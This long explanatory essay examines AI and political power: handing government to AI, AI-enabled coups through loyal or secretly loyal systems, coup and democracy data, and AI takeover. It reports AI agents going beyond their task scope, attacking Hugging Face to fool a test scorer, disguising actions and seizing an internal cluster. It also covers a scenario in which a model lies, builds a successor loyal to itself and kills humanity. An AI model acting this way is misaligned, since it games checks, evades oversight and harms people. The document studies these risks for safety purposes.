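Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea in his autumn 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He first distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should displace people as rulers of Earth, even if this means killing them or overriding their interests. Alexander rejects successionism. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests well.

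Alexander suspects people find this strange because they think of the state as an expression of national life, led by someone like themselves. He prefers a liberal view of the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. If robots could collect rubbish more safely than people, cities would eventually use them. He sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently.

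AI soldiers would obey a would-be dictator whose orders many human soldiers might refuse, so Alexander's mildest proposal is to align them to democracy itself instead of to any person or group. Requiring several officials to approve each order would not be enough, because those officials could seize power together. He acknowledges that such an army would already be a kind of handover, since democracy would ultimately depend on what the AI systems valued. In his view, this is not fundamentally different from relying on human soldiers, "just more final".

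Alexander calls this proposal "Kemalist AI". The name recalls the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and removed elected governments several times. An AI army that protected democracy on its own judgement would likewise have to decide what democracy requires. If two candidates both claimed to have won a close election and the courts were divided, it would have to choose whom to obey. Human soldiers would face the same choice, but they might disagree, and enough of them might refuse to act. Thousands of copies of one AI system would probably all make the same choice, even if it was wrong.

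Alexander then imagines a constitutional amendment that lets AI run for president. In 2028, voters choose between four well-known human politicians and Claude 10, an imaginary future version of Anthropic's AI model. He stipulates that Claude 10 is perfectly aligned, cannot lie, and is better than its opponents in every measurable way. It defers to the public when it should, and its policies are closer to the reader's own than any other candidate's. Alexander thinks anyone who votes for competence and good character, rather than for a president who resembles them, should find it hard to reject Claude 10. He also fears that another fifty years of worsening human politics would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or "some form of annihilation".

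If voters elected an AI president for four years and could vote it out at the next election, they would be delegating power rather than abdicating. The change would still be drastic, because no person could overrule the president's day-to-day decisions. But most objections to permanent rule by AI would be much weaker.

The essay also proposes a parliament of AI delegates. Its most extreme proposal is to abdicate entirely to a godlike AI that people have satisfied themselves is fully aligned. Alexander asks why people should not simply tell such a system to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

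### Teslo and Sorota on self-government

In a November reply, *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026), a scientist who writes about AI, describes meeting people in San Francisco who considered permanent rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes available. One of them, who worked at a large AI company, did not want this outcome, but he feared extinction more and saw no alternative once superintelligence existed.

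Teslo considers handover a serious loss even if it goes well and people live comfortably, because the direction of their civilisation would be "no longer ours to decide". She asks when most of humanity would have agreed to this, what democracy could mean afterwards, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. She believes that deciding their own future is part of what makes people's lives go well, and that good government by an AI could not replace it.

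Alexander could reply that most people already decide very little about their future. Andrew Sorota agrees with that description but draws a different conclusion from it. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, he argues that modern democracies have taught citizens a "paradigm of deference", in which people vote every few years, if at all, while elected officials, regulators and experts make the daily decisions. He accepts that deference often makes sense, since neurosurgeons should make neurosurgical decisions. But people used to leaving complex questions to specialists may also leave moral ones to AI, such as who should bear the cost of a tax cut.

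Sorota's argument explains why people might put up little resistance to a handover, but it does not show that they would lose nothing by it. Citizens who ignore a central bank for years can still elect politicians who will change its mandate. They would not have that control over an authority that nobody can remove, even if daily life felt the same at first.

### If AI governed better by every measure

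If the AI in Alexander's election really did govern better than people, refusing it would allow deaths from childhood diseases and poverty that the AI would have prevented. Anyone who refuses needs reasons strong enough to justify that harm.

One reason is that "better" can be unclear when people rank options differently. Suppose three voters must decide how to spend some public money. Ana ranks higher Child Benefit first, nurseries second and tax cuts third. Ben ranks nurseries first, tax cuts second and higher Child Benefit third. Cara ranks tax cuts first, higher Child Benefit second and nurseries third. Two of the three prefer higher Child Benefit to nurseries, two prefer nurseries to tax cuts, and two prefer tax cuts to higher Child Benefit, so whichever option the government chooses, a majority would prefer another.

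The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is general. With three or more options, no method of combining everyone's rankings into one consistent group ranking can satisfy a few modest fairness conditions for every possible set of rankings. Two of these conditions are that no single person always gets their way, and that the group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two. The theorem does not apply if people's happiness can be measured on a common scale. But Koenfucius's article, an interview with Claude, points out that nobody knows whether one person's seven out of ten means the same as another's, and more intelligence would not supply a common scale.

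A superintelligent ruler would therefore still have to choose between competing values. Human governments face the same choices and often make them badly. But under a human government, Ana, Ben and Cara can argue about the choice and make a different one after the next election.

A second difficulty is verifying that the AI is aligned, which Alexander avoids by assuming that his candidate is perfectly aligned. Real voters would have to infer this from the system's record. But that record would come from a period when people could still correct the system or switch it off, and a system with bad goals might behave well only until that period ended. A clean record would therefore be good evidence of the system's competence but weaker evidence of how it would behave once nobody could remove it.

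Even perfect verification would not solve the problem of binding later generations. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and suggested that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones build, and that constant renewal would make government unstable. Most countries have followed Madison but let later generations amend their constitutions, a power that a permanent handover would remove. Most people born under a good AI government might be glad to have it, as defenders of a handover could argue, but they would have had no say in the choice and could not change it if they objected.

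John Stuart Mill considered a human version of the same question in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought people were badly mistaken when they said, as they often did, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good monarch could be guaranteed. Even if the monarch made every decision well, the subjects would have no reason to think about public affairs, because their opinions would change nothing. He expected their abilities to decline and their concerns to shrink to their private lives.

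Loss of civic skill would also make a handover harder to reverse. After forty years of AI government, a country might have nobody who had written a budget, run a ministry or negotiated a treaty. After far smaller changes, HMRC, the UK tax authority, had trouble finding enough staff who could check payroll records. An AI government could help preserve these skills by leaving some real decisions to people, such as how to run schools and towns, though some of the results would be worse.

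The remaining reason is the value of ruling oneself, and here Alexander and Teslo disagree most deeply. If government is only a service, people should choose the best provider. But adults generally do not accept a guardian who would choose their jobs and partners for them, even if the guardian would choose better, and many feel the same way about their country. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935 while it was still under American rule, reportedly said that he preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans, because Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. Alexander's remark about wanting leaders who look like oneself does not answer this argument, which is about the power to change the government.

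Voters who gave final authority to AI would mostly lose their equal status as citizens whose rulers have to answer to them. Each would lose little control, because one vote among millions gives a person almost none, so the loss may seem minor compared with better hospitals. It is still reasonable to value that status highly, though not without limit. A family that might starve under human government and would be safe under AI has good reason to choose AI.

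These reasons are much stronger against a permanent handover than against a limited term. A country that tried an AI president for four years could learn whether the AI governed well, keep most of its civic skills, and leave the decision open to later voters.

### The risk of drift over a century

A system could be well aligned on the day of the handover and change later. Its developers might update it, it might learn from new data, or it might apply its original goals badly in a world that its designers did not foresee. If *r* is the chance of harmful drift in any one year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is

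1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If the chance of harmful drift is 1% each year, the system has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of remaining sound for a century and about a 63% chance of drifting harmfully within that time.

| Yearly chance of harmful drift | Chance within four years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 1% |

A system with a 1% yearly risk of drifting might be acceptable for a single four-year term, over which the risk is about 4%. Keeping the risk to 1% over a century would require a yearly risk a hundred times lower, about one in 10,000.

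Nobody could easily demonstrate such a low risk. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below one in 10,000, people would need to see about 30,000 years of operation without a failure. A thousand towns, each with its own AI mayor, could supply that in 30 years. But if every mayor were a copy of the same system, a hidden fault might affect all of them at once, so the trial would provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent years would. The trial would also involve mayors whom people could still remove, so it would not test an AI with final authority.

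The calculation assumes the same risk every year. If most faults appear early, a system that has worked well for decades is safer than the calculation implies, and a handover after a long trial would be less reckless than an immediate one. If the risk grows as the world changes, the calculation underestimates it.

Human government carries risks too. If Alexander is right about where politics is heading, its yearly chance of disaster might also be 1%, and an AI system with a 0.1% risk would be safer. This is his best reply to the argument from drift, though its strength depends on whether the human disaster would be permanent. Human dictatorships have so far ended, because dictators die, lose wars or lose their supporters. A dictator with an AI army might not have these weaknesses, and preventing such a dictatorship is one motive for a handover. But Alexander's view of the next fifty years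 is a guess, and a handover meant to prevent a permanent dictatorship could create one if the AI drifted.

### Terms that voters can end

Elections could limit how long the harm from an AI president's drift lasted, though they would not prevent the drift itself. Suppose a country uses AI presidents for a century, each with a 1% chance of drifting each year. Every four years, voters can replace the president with a sound system that carries the same risk. The table counts the year drift occurs as a harmful year.

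| Arrangement | Expected years under a drifted system, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Permanent handover | 37 |
| Four-year terms; voters remove a drifted system one time in ten | 21 |
| Four-year terms; voters remove it half the time | 6 |
| Four-year terms; voters always remove it | 2.5 |

Elections help a great deal even if voters miss the problem half the time, but much less if they rarely notice it. A drifted system would have reasons to hide the drift, and a president with superhuman persuasion might hide it well. If it could also control the count or ignore the result, the chance of removal would fall to zero, and the country would have handed over power permanently without meaning to.

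To keep the power to reverse the decision, a country could make the AI's authority expire unless voters renewed it. Power would then return to people by default, but they could use it only if the country had kept enough trained officials. People, or at least a separately built system, would have to count the votes and investigate the president's conduct.

Someone would also have to enforce the result. If the army were also made up of AI systems, as Alexander proposes, those systems would have to remove an AI president who refused to leave. An army built from the same model as the president might have drifted in the same way, and voters would then have no way to end the president's term.

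## A small group taking power with AI

An army of AI systems could keep a human ruler in office as easily as it could keep an AI president in office. Until now, anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed thousands of people to carry out orders, and those people could refuse.

### Why plotters need other people

The leaders of a coup need officers to pass on their orders, soldiers to follow them, officials to pay salaries, and workers to run the trains and power stations. If enough of these people refuse, the coup can fail even when its leaders hold some of the country's highest offices.

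In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials tried to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev from signing a treaty that would have given more power to the Soviet republics. They included the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, so they formally commanded most of the country's armed force. On 18 August they confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day they declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, called for a general strike, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the Russian parliament building. Some tank crews joined them. The plotters wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the building, but its officers refused. Three protesters died in the early hours of 21 August, and the defence minister withdrew the troops later that day.

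*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) classes this as a failed coup because the plotters did not hold power for seven days. It gives a similar example from Senegal, where Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's 1962 coup attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

Suppose a plan needs 20 commanders, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real commanders watch each other, so refusal can spread. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they back whichever side they expect to win. A visible refusal like the Alpha unit's can persuade other commanders that the plotters are losing, but it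 wouldn't sway AI systems that obeyed regardless of who was winning.

Rulers already work hard to secure this kind of loyalty. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded Niger's presidential guard for twelve years, then in 2023 overthrew the elected president he was supposed to protect. The guard has since received the best equipment and the safest postings, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). AllAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes how front-line soldiers rose against Tchiani on 29 August 2026 and fought loyal forces in the capital for several hours. Loyal units regained control with Russian support. Tchiani survived because enough armed people stayed on his side, but his own coup shows that a guard can turn on a ruler. A reliable AI guard that obeyed only him would remove that danger.

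### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways AI could make this easier.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Heads of state and military commanders are well placed to do this because they already have the authority to give orders and to reorganise the people under them. The AI would have to be capable of those jobs, be deployed widely enough for the state to function without people who might refuse orders, and be designed to put the leader's orders above the law. A president could do much of this openly and justify it as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign rival.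 But doing it openly would give legislators and generals a chance to object while they could still stop it.

AI systems could also appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else. The leaders of AI projects are best placed to arrange this because they control how the systems are trained. They would have to hide this loyalty from colleagues and testers, then wait for a government or army to give the systems important work. If AI systems help build their successors, the loyalty might spread to later systems whose human developers know nothing about it.

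Even AI systems with no hidden loyalty could help a group take power if it kept the most capable ones to itself. Senior people in an AI project, or the officials who supervise it, might have the equivalent of millions of expert planners and weapons designers before anyone else did. They could gain influence until the government could no longer resist them. They would not have to wait for the army to replace its soldiers with machines, but they would need a large lead over rivals and enough secrecy to use it before others reacted.

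A president and the head of an AI company could combine legal authority with control of the technology. They would have to trust systems that few other people could check, so they might end up helping an AI takeover. Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, and the case for expecting one depends on AI becoming much better at replacing soldiers and officials than it is now.

### Concentrated power without a coup

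Hadshar has since described a wider danger in which a small group gains control without any single seizure of power. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she named three dynamics that could reinforce each other: people might deliberately grab power, a few organisations might come to dominate the economy, and the public might become less able to understand and respond to what was happening.

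She begins her explanation of economic dominance with the difficulty of turning money into work. A billionaire who wants to launch a huge project today has to find skilled people, persuade them to join and organise them. Large organisations become inefficient, and the supply of workers grows slowly. With advanced AI, a company could buy more computing power and run more copies of a system, so its workforce might grow tenfold or a hundredfold while its competitors stayed the same size. Wealthy people would be able to gain power more quickly, and could use that power to become wealthier.

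Hadshar expects strong organisations to take power mainly by using their AI workforces to make better strategic decisions, strike deals and turn public opinion against opponents, rather than by using robot armies. Within each organisation, AI might also replace employees who could have objected, leaving a few executives in control.

She gives the example of a United States in which everyone can still vote. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from technology companies' biased AI systems, so their choices favour candidates who approve of those companies. Few people have jobs, and elections depend on who offers the most generous payments. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. This is a form of hollowing that some people deliberately encourage and benefit from.

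Hadshar argues that people may trust AI systems for information about the powerful people who built them, because events may move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. She worries especially about journalists and supreme courts, who check power more directly than most voters do. If reporters and judges rely on the same company's system to sort the evidence, its owner might not need to influence the whole public.

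Almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including many people who are powerful now, so they have good reason to unite against it. Hadshar takes this objection seriously and thinks AI could also make the majority more powerful by helping large numbers of people coordinate. But she doubts that people will act sensibly just because the danger is serious, since they often haven't in the past. Her argument is persuasive about how the three dynamics could combine, but it is an illustration and gives little idea of how likely that is. She says she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its 2025 level.

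### How often coups happen and succeed

Past coups are a starting point for judging the risk. Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting chief executive. One edition of their data, which begins in 1950, lists 491 attempts, of which 245, or about half, succeeded. That is about four attempts and two successes per country per century.

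Many countries are far from the average. Bolivia had 23 coup attempts, while many countries had none. Noon Post, using a slightly later total, puts 220 of 492 attempts in Africa. Index on Censorship reported that successful coups worldwide averaged about one a year in the decade before 2021, but that Africa alone had 13 attempts and eight successes from 2021 to 2023. These figures may change, because Powell announced substantial revisions to the data in August 2026.

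Refusal may be a stronger safeguard than a coup success rate of one half implies. Powell and Thyne deliberately leave out plots and rumours because they are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them. A general who wants to seize power but cannot find enough officers to join him therefore does not appear in the data. Most recorded attempts are by people who thought they had enough support. AI could make coups more common even if the success rate stayed at 50%, because people who now give up could go ahead.

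The historical coup rate is a poor guide to the risk in rich, long-established democracies, where successful military coups have been extremely rare. The data don't show why these countries have been safe. If the main reason is that their soldiers and officials would refuse to take part in a coup, replacing those people with AI could remove much of the protection. AI would make less difference if coups are rare because voters can already change the government peacefully.

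### Elected leaders are the more common threat

Powell and Thyne also exclude *self-coups*, in which leaders already in office seize powers they do not legally have, and removed 52 of them from their list of possible coups. Excluding them makes sense for a study of how leaders lose office, but it leaves out one of the easiest ways to seize power with AI.

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg measures these slower changes by asking thousands of experts to assess elections, courts, the media and other institutions. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 countries, with 41% of the world's population, were becoming less democratic in 2025, compared with 12 countries in 2005. The world now has 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and 74% of people live in the autocracies.

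Experts' judgements can be wrong, and measures of democracy differ. Our World in Data (2022, updated April 2026) finds that the leading measures all show a substantial decline, but calls it uncertain and limited. Some declines can also be reversed. Of the 18 countries that Nord and colleagues found becoming more democratic, ten were recovering from an earlier decline.

*How Democracies Die* (Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2018) argues that elected governments have caused most democratic breakdowns since the end of the Cold War. Elected leaders have advantages over generals. They can appoint judges and officials, direct budgets and propose laws, so many of their steps are legal. Their supporters may prefer a leader who weakens the courts to an opponent who would respect them. Each step may seem too minor for soldiers or civil servants to refuse to carry it out. Foreign governments also find it easier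 to react to a coup than to a gradual takeover. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) notes that American law bars direct aid to governments whose leaders came to power through a military coup. An elected leader who slowly takes over the courts would not normally trigger that rule.

Nord and colleagues describe a rapid concentration of power in the US presidency in 2025. On their measure, Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest level in over a century, while the quality of elections stayed stable. This decline did not depend on advanced AI.

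South Korea shows how much it can matter when soldiers refuse orders, even those of an elected leader. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers acted slowly, and commanders did not carry out orders to remove lawmakers. All 190 members who reached the chamber voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within about six hours. The Constitutional Court later removed him from office.

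An AI system that obeyed Yoon might have cleared the chamber before the vote. A more patient president might never need to clear it, because he could first replace prosecutors, election officials and police with AI systems that followed his instructions. Each contract for these systems could be legal and might even improve public services. The record of elected leaders suggests that anyone trying to prevent an AI-enabled seizure of power should watch how governments use AI in ordinary times, as well as who could command it in an emergency.

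### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps rulers control their populations comes from China. As noted earlier, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues found that facial recognition helped local governments suppress unrest. *AI-tocracy* (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest in an area, the local government bought significantly more facial-recognition technology, along with more high-resolution cameras.

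Showing that the purchases worked is harder. Governments bought more where they expected trouble, so comparing areas with and without the technology could mislead. The researchers instead used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside officials' control. Weather that encourages protest led to less unrest in areas that had invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere, after accounting for differences such as how rich each area was.

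This is good but indirect evidence that the technology reduced protest. News reports may also miss protests, especially where local censorship is strict. The companies that won these contracts then developed more software for governments and private customers, so spending on repression helped pay for better technology.

The study is more relevant to keeping power than to seizing it, because China was already an autocracy. Its governments still needed people to make arrests and run prisons, but facial recognition made those people more effective by helping them find protesters. In the concession formula, this reduces the chance that resistance succeeds. A group that seized power elsewhere might use facial recognition to discourage the kind of strikes and crowds that helped defeat the Soviet plotters.

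### Would superintelligence end democracy by default?

Some people argue that superintelligence would end liberal democracy "by strong default", even if it were perfectly aligned. Suppose an American military research agency builds the first superintelligence and the head of the project keeps control of it. The project head could use it to defeat the army if the president ordered troops to capture the data centres, and could ignore any law Congress passed to take control. Democracy would then survive only if the project head allowed it to, and it would matter little whether a democracy or a dictatorship had built the system.

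The argument has two exceptions. A superintelligence might protect democracy, as discussed earlier for AI armies aligned to democracy. Or AI might develop slowly, with control widely shared at every stage and no new generation able to overpower all copies of the previous one.

Critics can reply that this second exception is more common than the argument implies. Rival companies and states also build powerful AI, and Congress, the courts and the armed forces could have their own systems. The head of the project would face both people with guns and opponents with comparable AI.

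The disagreement is largely about how much advantage a lead in time gives. If a project's capacity doubles every *D* months and it is *L* months ahead of a rival on the same path, it has 2^(*L*/*D*) times the rival's capacity. The table shows a hypothetical leader with five equal rivals that are all six months behind and can pool their capacities.

| Time for capacity to double | Leader's advantage over one rival | All five rivals together, compared with the leader |
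|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 3.5 times as much |
| 6 months | 2 times | 2.5 times as much |
| 2 months | 8 times | 0.6 times as much |
| 1 month | 64 times | 0.08 times as much |

A six-month lead is not nearly enough to defeat everyone else if computing capacity doubles every year, but it could be decisive if AI improves itself so quickly that capacity doubles every month. These rates are invented, and the comparison assumes that rivals combine against the leader, which they might not do in time. Computing capacity also does not translate directly into power, since an army needs factories, fuel and weapons, which take time to produce.

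The word "default" is therefore too strong. It would be accurate only if the project had a very large lead and its head could use the system alone, with hundreds of engineers, guards and suppliers unable to stop it. But the argument is right about a weakness in legal controls. A law or court order works because people enforce it, and it would not restrain someone whose AI systems could defeat the enforcers.

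Rivalry among several powerful groups might prevent any one of them from ruling alone but still fail to preserve democracy. Hadshar suggests that AI systems might be able to enforce permanent agreements, so a few powerful states or companies could divide control among themselves. Citizens would gain little from this arrangement because they couldn't vote any of those powers out. Rivalry protects democracy better when elected legislatures and courts also have capable AI.

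### Safeguards and the objection to each

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers build AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as the Alpha unit's officers did. But a coup can be hard to recognise, particularly when an elected leader carries it out through a series of legal steps. If the system is too cautious, it may refuse lawful orders, and if it always defers to the government, it may help a self-coup. Whoever controls the training might also remove the rule. But if developers made the rule impossible to remove, nobody could later correct a mistake in it.

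Independent audits could look for hidden loyalties before an army or ministry uses an AI system, though a well-hidden loyalty might pass. Hadshar is also concerned that audits could remove a check on the government. A company that feared its government might secretly build in a way to disable its systems if officials tried to use them to seize power. Removing this feature would protect the government from the company, but it would also make it easier for officials to seize power. This is a weak reason to permit hidden loyalties, since the public would have to trust the company's secret judgement. It would be safer to make any power to disable a system public and divide it among several institutions.

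Governments could also supervise AI developers more closely, with inspectors who know what the most capable systems can do and who is using them. This would make exclusive access harder to hide from the state. But it would also give officials knowledge and influence they could abuse, so the danger may move from the company to the government. Reporting to a legislature that includes opposition members would reduce this problem more than reporting only to the president, though legislators would need their own experts to understand the reports.

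Sharing advanced systems among companies, courts and branches of government would make it harder for any one group to get far ahead. Hadshar favours giving several branches access to the best systems. However, wider access would give more people a chance to misuse or steal the systems, and the most capable ones are expensive to run. Limited sharing avoids some of this risk. For example, a parliament could use a system to examine the government's plans without receiving a copy that its staff could alter, as long as the government could not cut off its access in a crisis.

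Better tools for understanding events could help citizens and journalists notice a seizure of power early enough to resist it. Hadshar considers this one of the most promising approaches because it would help against all three of her dynamics. But tools for coordinating protests can also help plotters organise a coup. Protesters may benefit more, since a small group can already organise in private while millions of strangers cannot. Plotters with better AI or control of the network could cancel out that advantage.

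*AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. A hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems would then be less likely to affect the whole army or civil service. This costs more, and systems from different suppliers may work badly together. It also offers little protection if a president can lawfully instruct all the systems, so a government would still need to keep people in jobs where refusal matters, such as counting votes, making arrests and commanding troops at home. Military leaders may object that human soldiers are too slow to face a foreign army of AI systems. A country could allow faster systems only for defence against foreign attack, but it would then have to ensure that their commander could not turn them on its own capital.

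## Conflict with AI systems, or between states over AI

An army of AI systems might also attack its own country's capital without orders from a human commander. No such AI takeover has happened, so the case for expecting one starts with an argument about what capable systems with the wrong goals would do.

### The argument for AI takeover

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six steps. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith asks whether all of the following will be true by 2070:

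1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. It is much harder to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build one that would, but that still looks attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage.
5. Together, these systems permanently disempower almost all of humanity.
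6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

Each step depends on the earlier ones having happened. Carlsmith put the probability that all of them happen at about 5% in 2021 and over 10% a year later, which he considered low but far too high to ignore.

An AI system could seek power only because power helps it achieve another goal. If a government told a system to reduce benefit fraud as far as possible, the system could find more fraud with access to every bank account, and none if ministers switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to seek the access and prevent the shutdown, even though nobody gave it either goal.

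Most of the dispute is about steps 3 and 5. Critics of step 3 say that developers test their systems and that nobody wants to buy a disobedient one. Carlsmith agrees that people will not use a system that is obviously failing, but he worries about systems that do well in every test, perhaps because they have worked out that good behaviour will get them deployed. He compares them to laboratory chimpanzees that scientists have made cleverer than people. If the chimpanzees could design vaccines and win elections for whoever employed them, someone would employ them outside the laboratory, whatever the risk.

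Step 5 is disputed because seeking power is much easier than getting it. An AI system trying to expand would need computers, money, factories and probably human workers. It would face people with their own AI systems, and possibly rival systems with different goals. People might also correct the problem before it became serious. Carlsmith notes that some countries greatly reduced their use of nuclear power after nuclear accidents, and that people have mostly avoided cloning humans although they probably could.

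He expects weaker systems to misbehave first, in incidents he calls "warning shots", but he doubts these will be enough. Developers may notice a problem and still fail to fix it. Penalising a system for lying, for example, may only teach it to avoid lies that people detect. More capable systems will also be better at judging what they can get away with, so the warnings could stop while the danger grows. Even if most developers become cautious, others may go ahead for profit or military advantage.

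### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software by giving tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from a set called ExploitGym. Each task required an agent to attack a program through one specified flaw, but an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into this way. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but many of those with impossible tasks found each other while looking for ways to cheat.

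METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, sent three researchers to OpenAI to investigate the behavior of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents divided up the work and gave each other assignments. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result.

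The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer never made this check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

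A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and then carried on. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and later gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. The company could have acted much sooner, because one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several other signs. The company also had software for monitoring agents' reasoning that would have alerted it more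 than a day before the breach, but it had not used this software on these tests.

OpenAI has since isolated the model mainly responsible, and it now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to software tools. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again after its agents probed US government websites.

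Other incidents were similar. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that AI agents can knowingly go beyond their instructions and coordinate on a large scale, but it does not show that they wanted to rule anyone. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents waited, and one told the others that a credential no longer worked. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on AI systems wanting to rule, however. These agents collected passwords, computing power and allies because these were useful for passing a test, and a system with a larger goal would have more reason to do the same. The attack is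 weaker evidence about whether AI systems could keep the power they gained, because it collapsed within days.

The attack also supports Carlsmith's doubts about warning shots. OpenAI called it a warning shot and is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. This training may work, or it may produce models that cheat less visibly. Wijk and colleagues found actions the agents had disguised in about 7% of the records they examined, although these were small and obvious experiments. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", since they were trying to fool the scorer.

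The investigation had limits that make these findings less certain. The researchers had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model to analyse it, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine. They also did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for judging the risk of takeover.

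One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, thinks the attack was more than halfway from the simple cheating researchers had seen six months earlier to a full takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she describes a path to takeover that begins inside an AI company. Agents secretly keep copies of themselves running on the company's computers and weaken the software meant to detect them. They recruit newer and more capable models as the company builds them. The company hands more of its work to these systems, until they control how it develops AI. By then, governments and armies may depend on the company's products.

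Cotra expects agents to be able to take the first of these steps by about early 2027. An agent that can hide inside a company is still far from being able to control an army, and her "half of the way" is a personal impression, not based on any agreed scale. Her path shows why a takeover might not look like an attack, since the company would seem to be doing well for most of it.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

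*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story month by month. An imaginary American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models and stays only a few months behind. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is doing most of the research, and the staff find evidence that it is working against them. The story splits when a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

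In the "race" ending, the committee fears losing to China and carries on after superficial fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. The successor gives politicians excellent advice and uses their fear of China to get permission for robot factories and new weapons. The American and Chinese systems then secretly make a deal that both governments mistake for a peace treaty. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

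In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who catch it lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds safer systems whose reasoning people can read. The United States keeps its lead by pooling its AI companies' computers and eventually reaches a settlement with China. People survive and become extremely rich. However, the committee controls the superintelligence, so a handful of executives and officials hold more power than any government in history, an arrangement voters never chose. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power".

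The first ending is therefore an AI takeover, while the second leaves a country much as an AI-enabled coup might.

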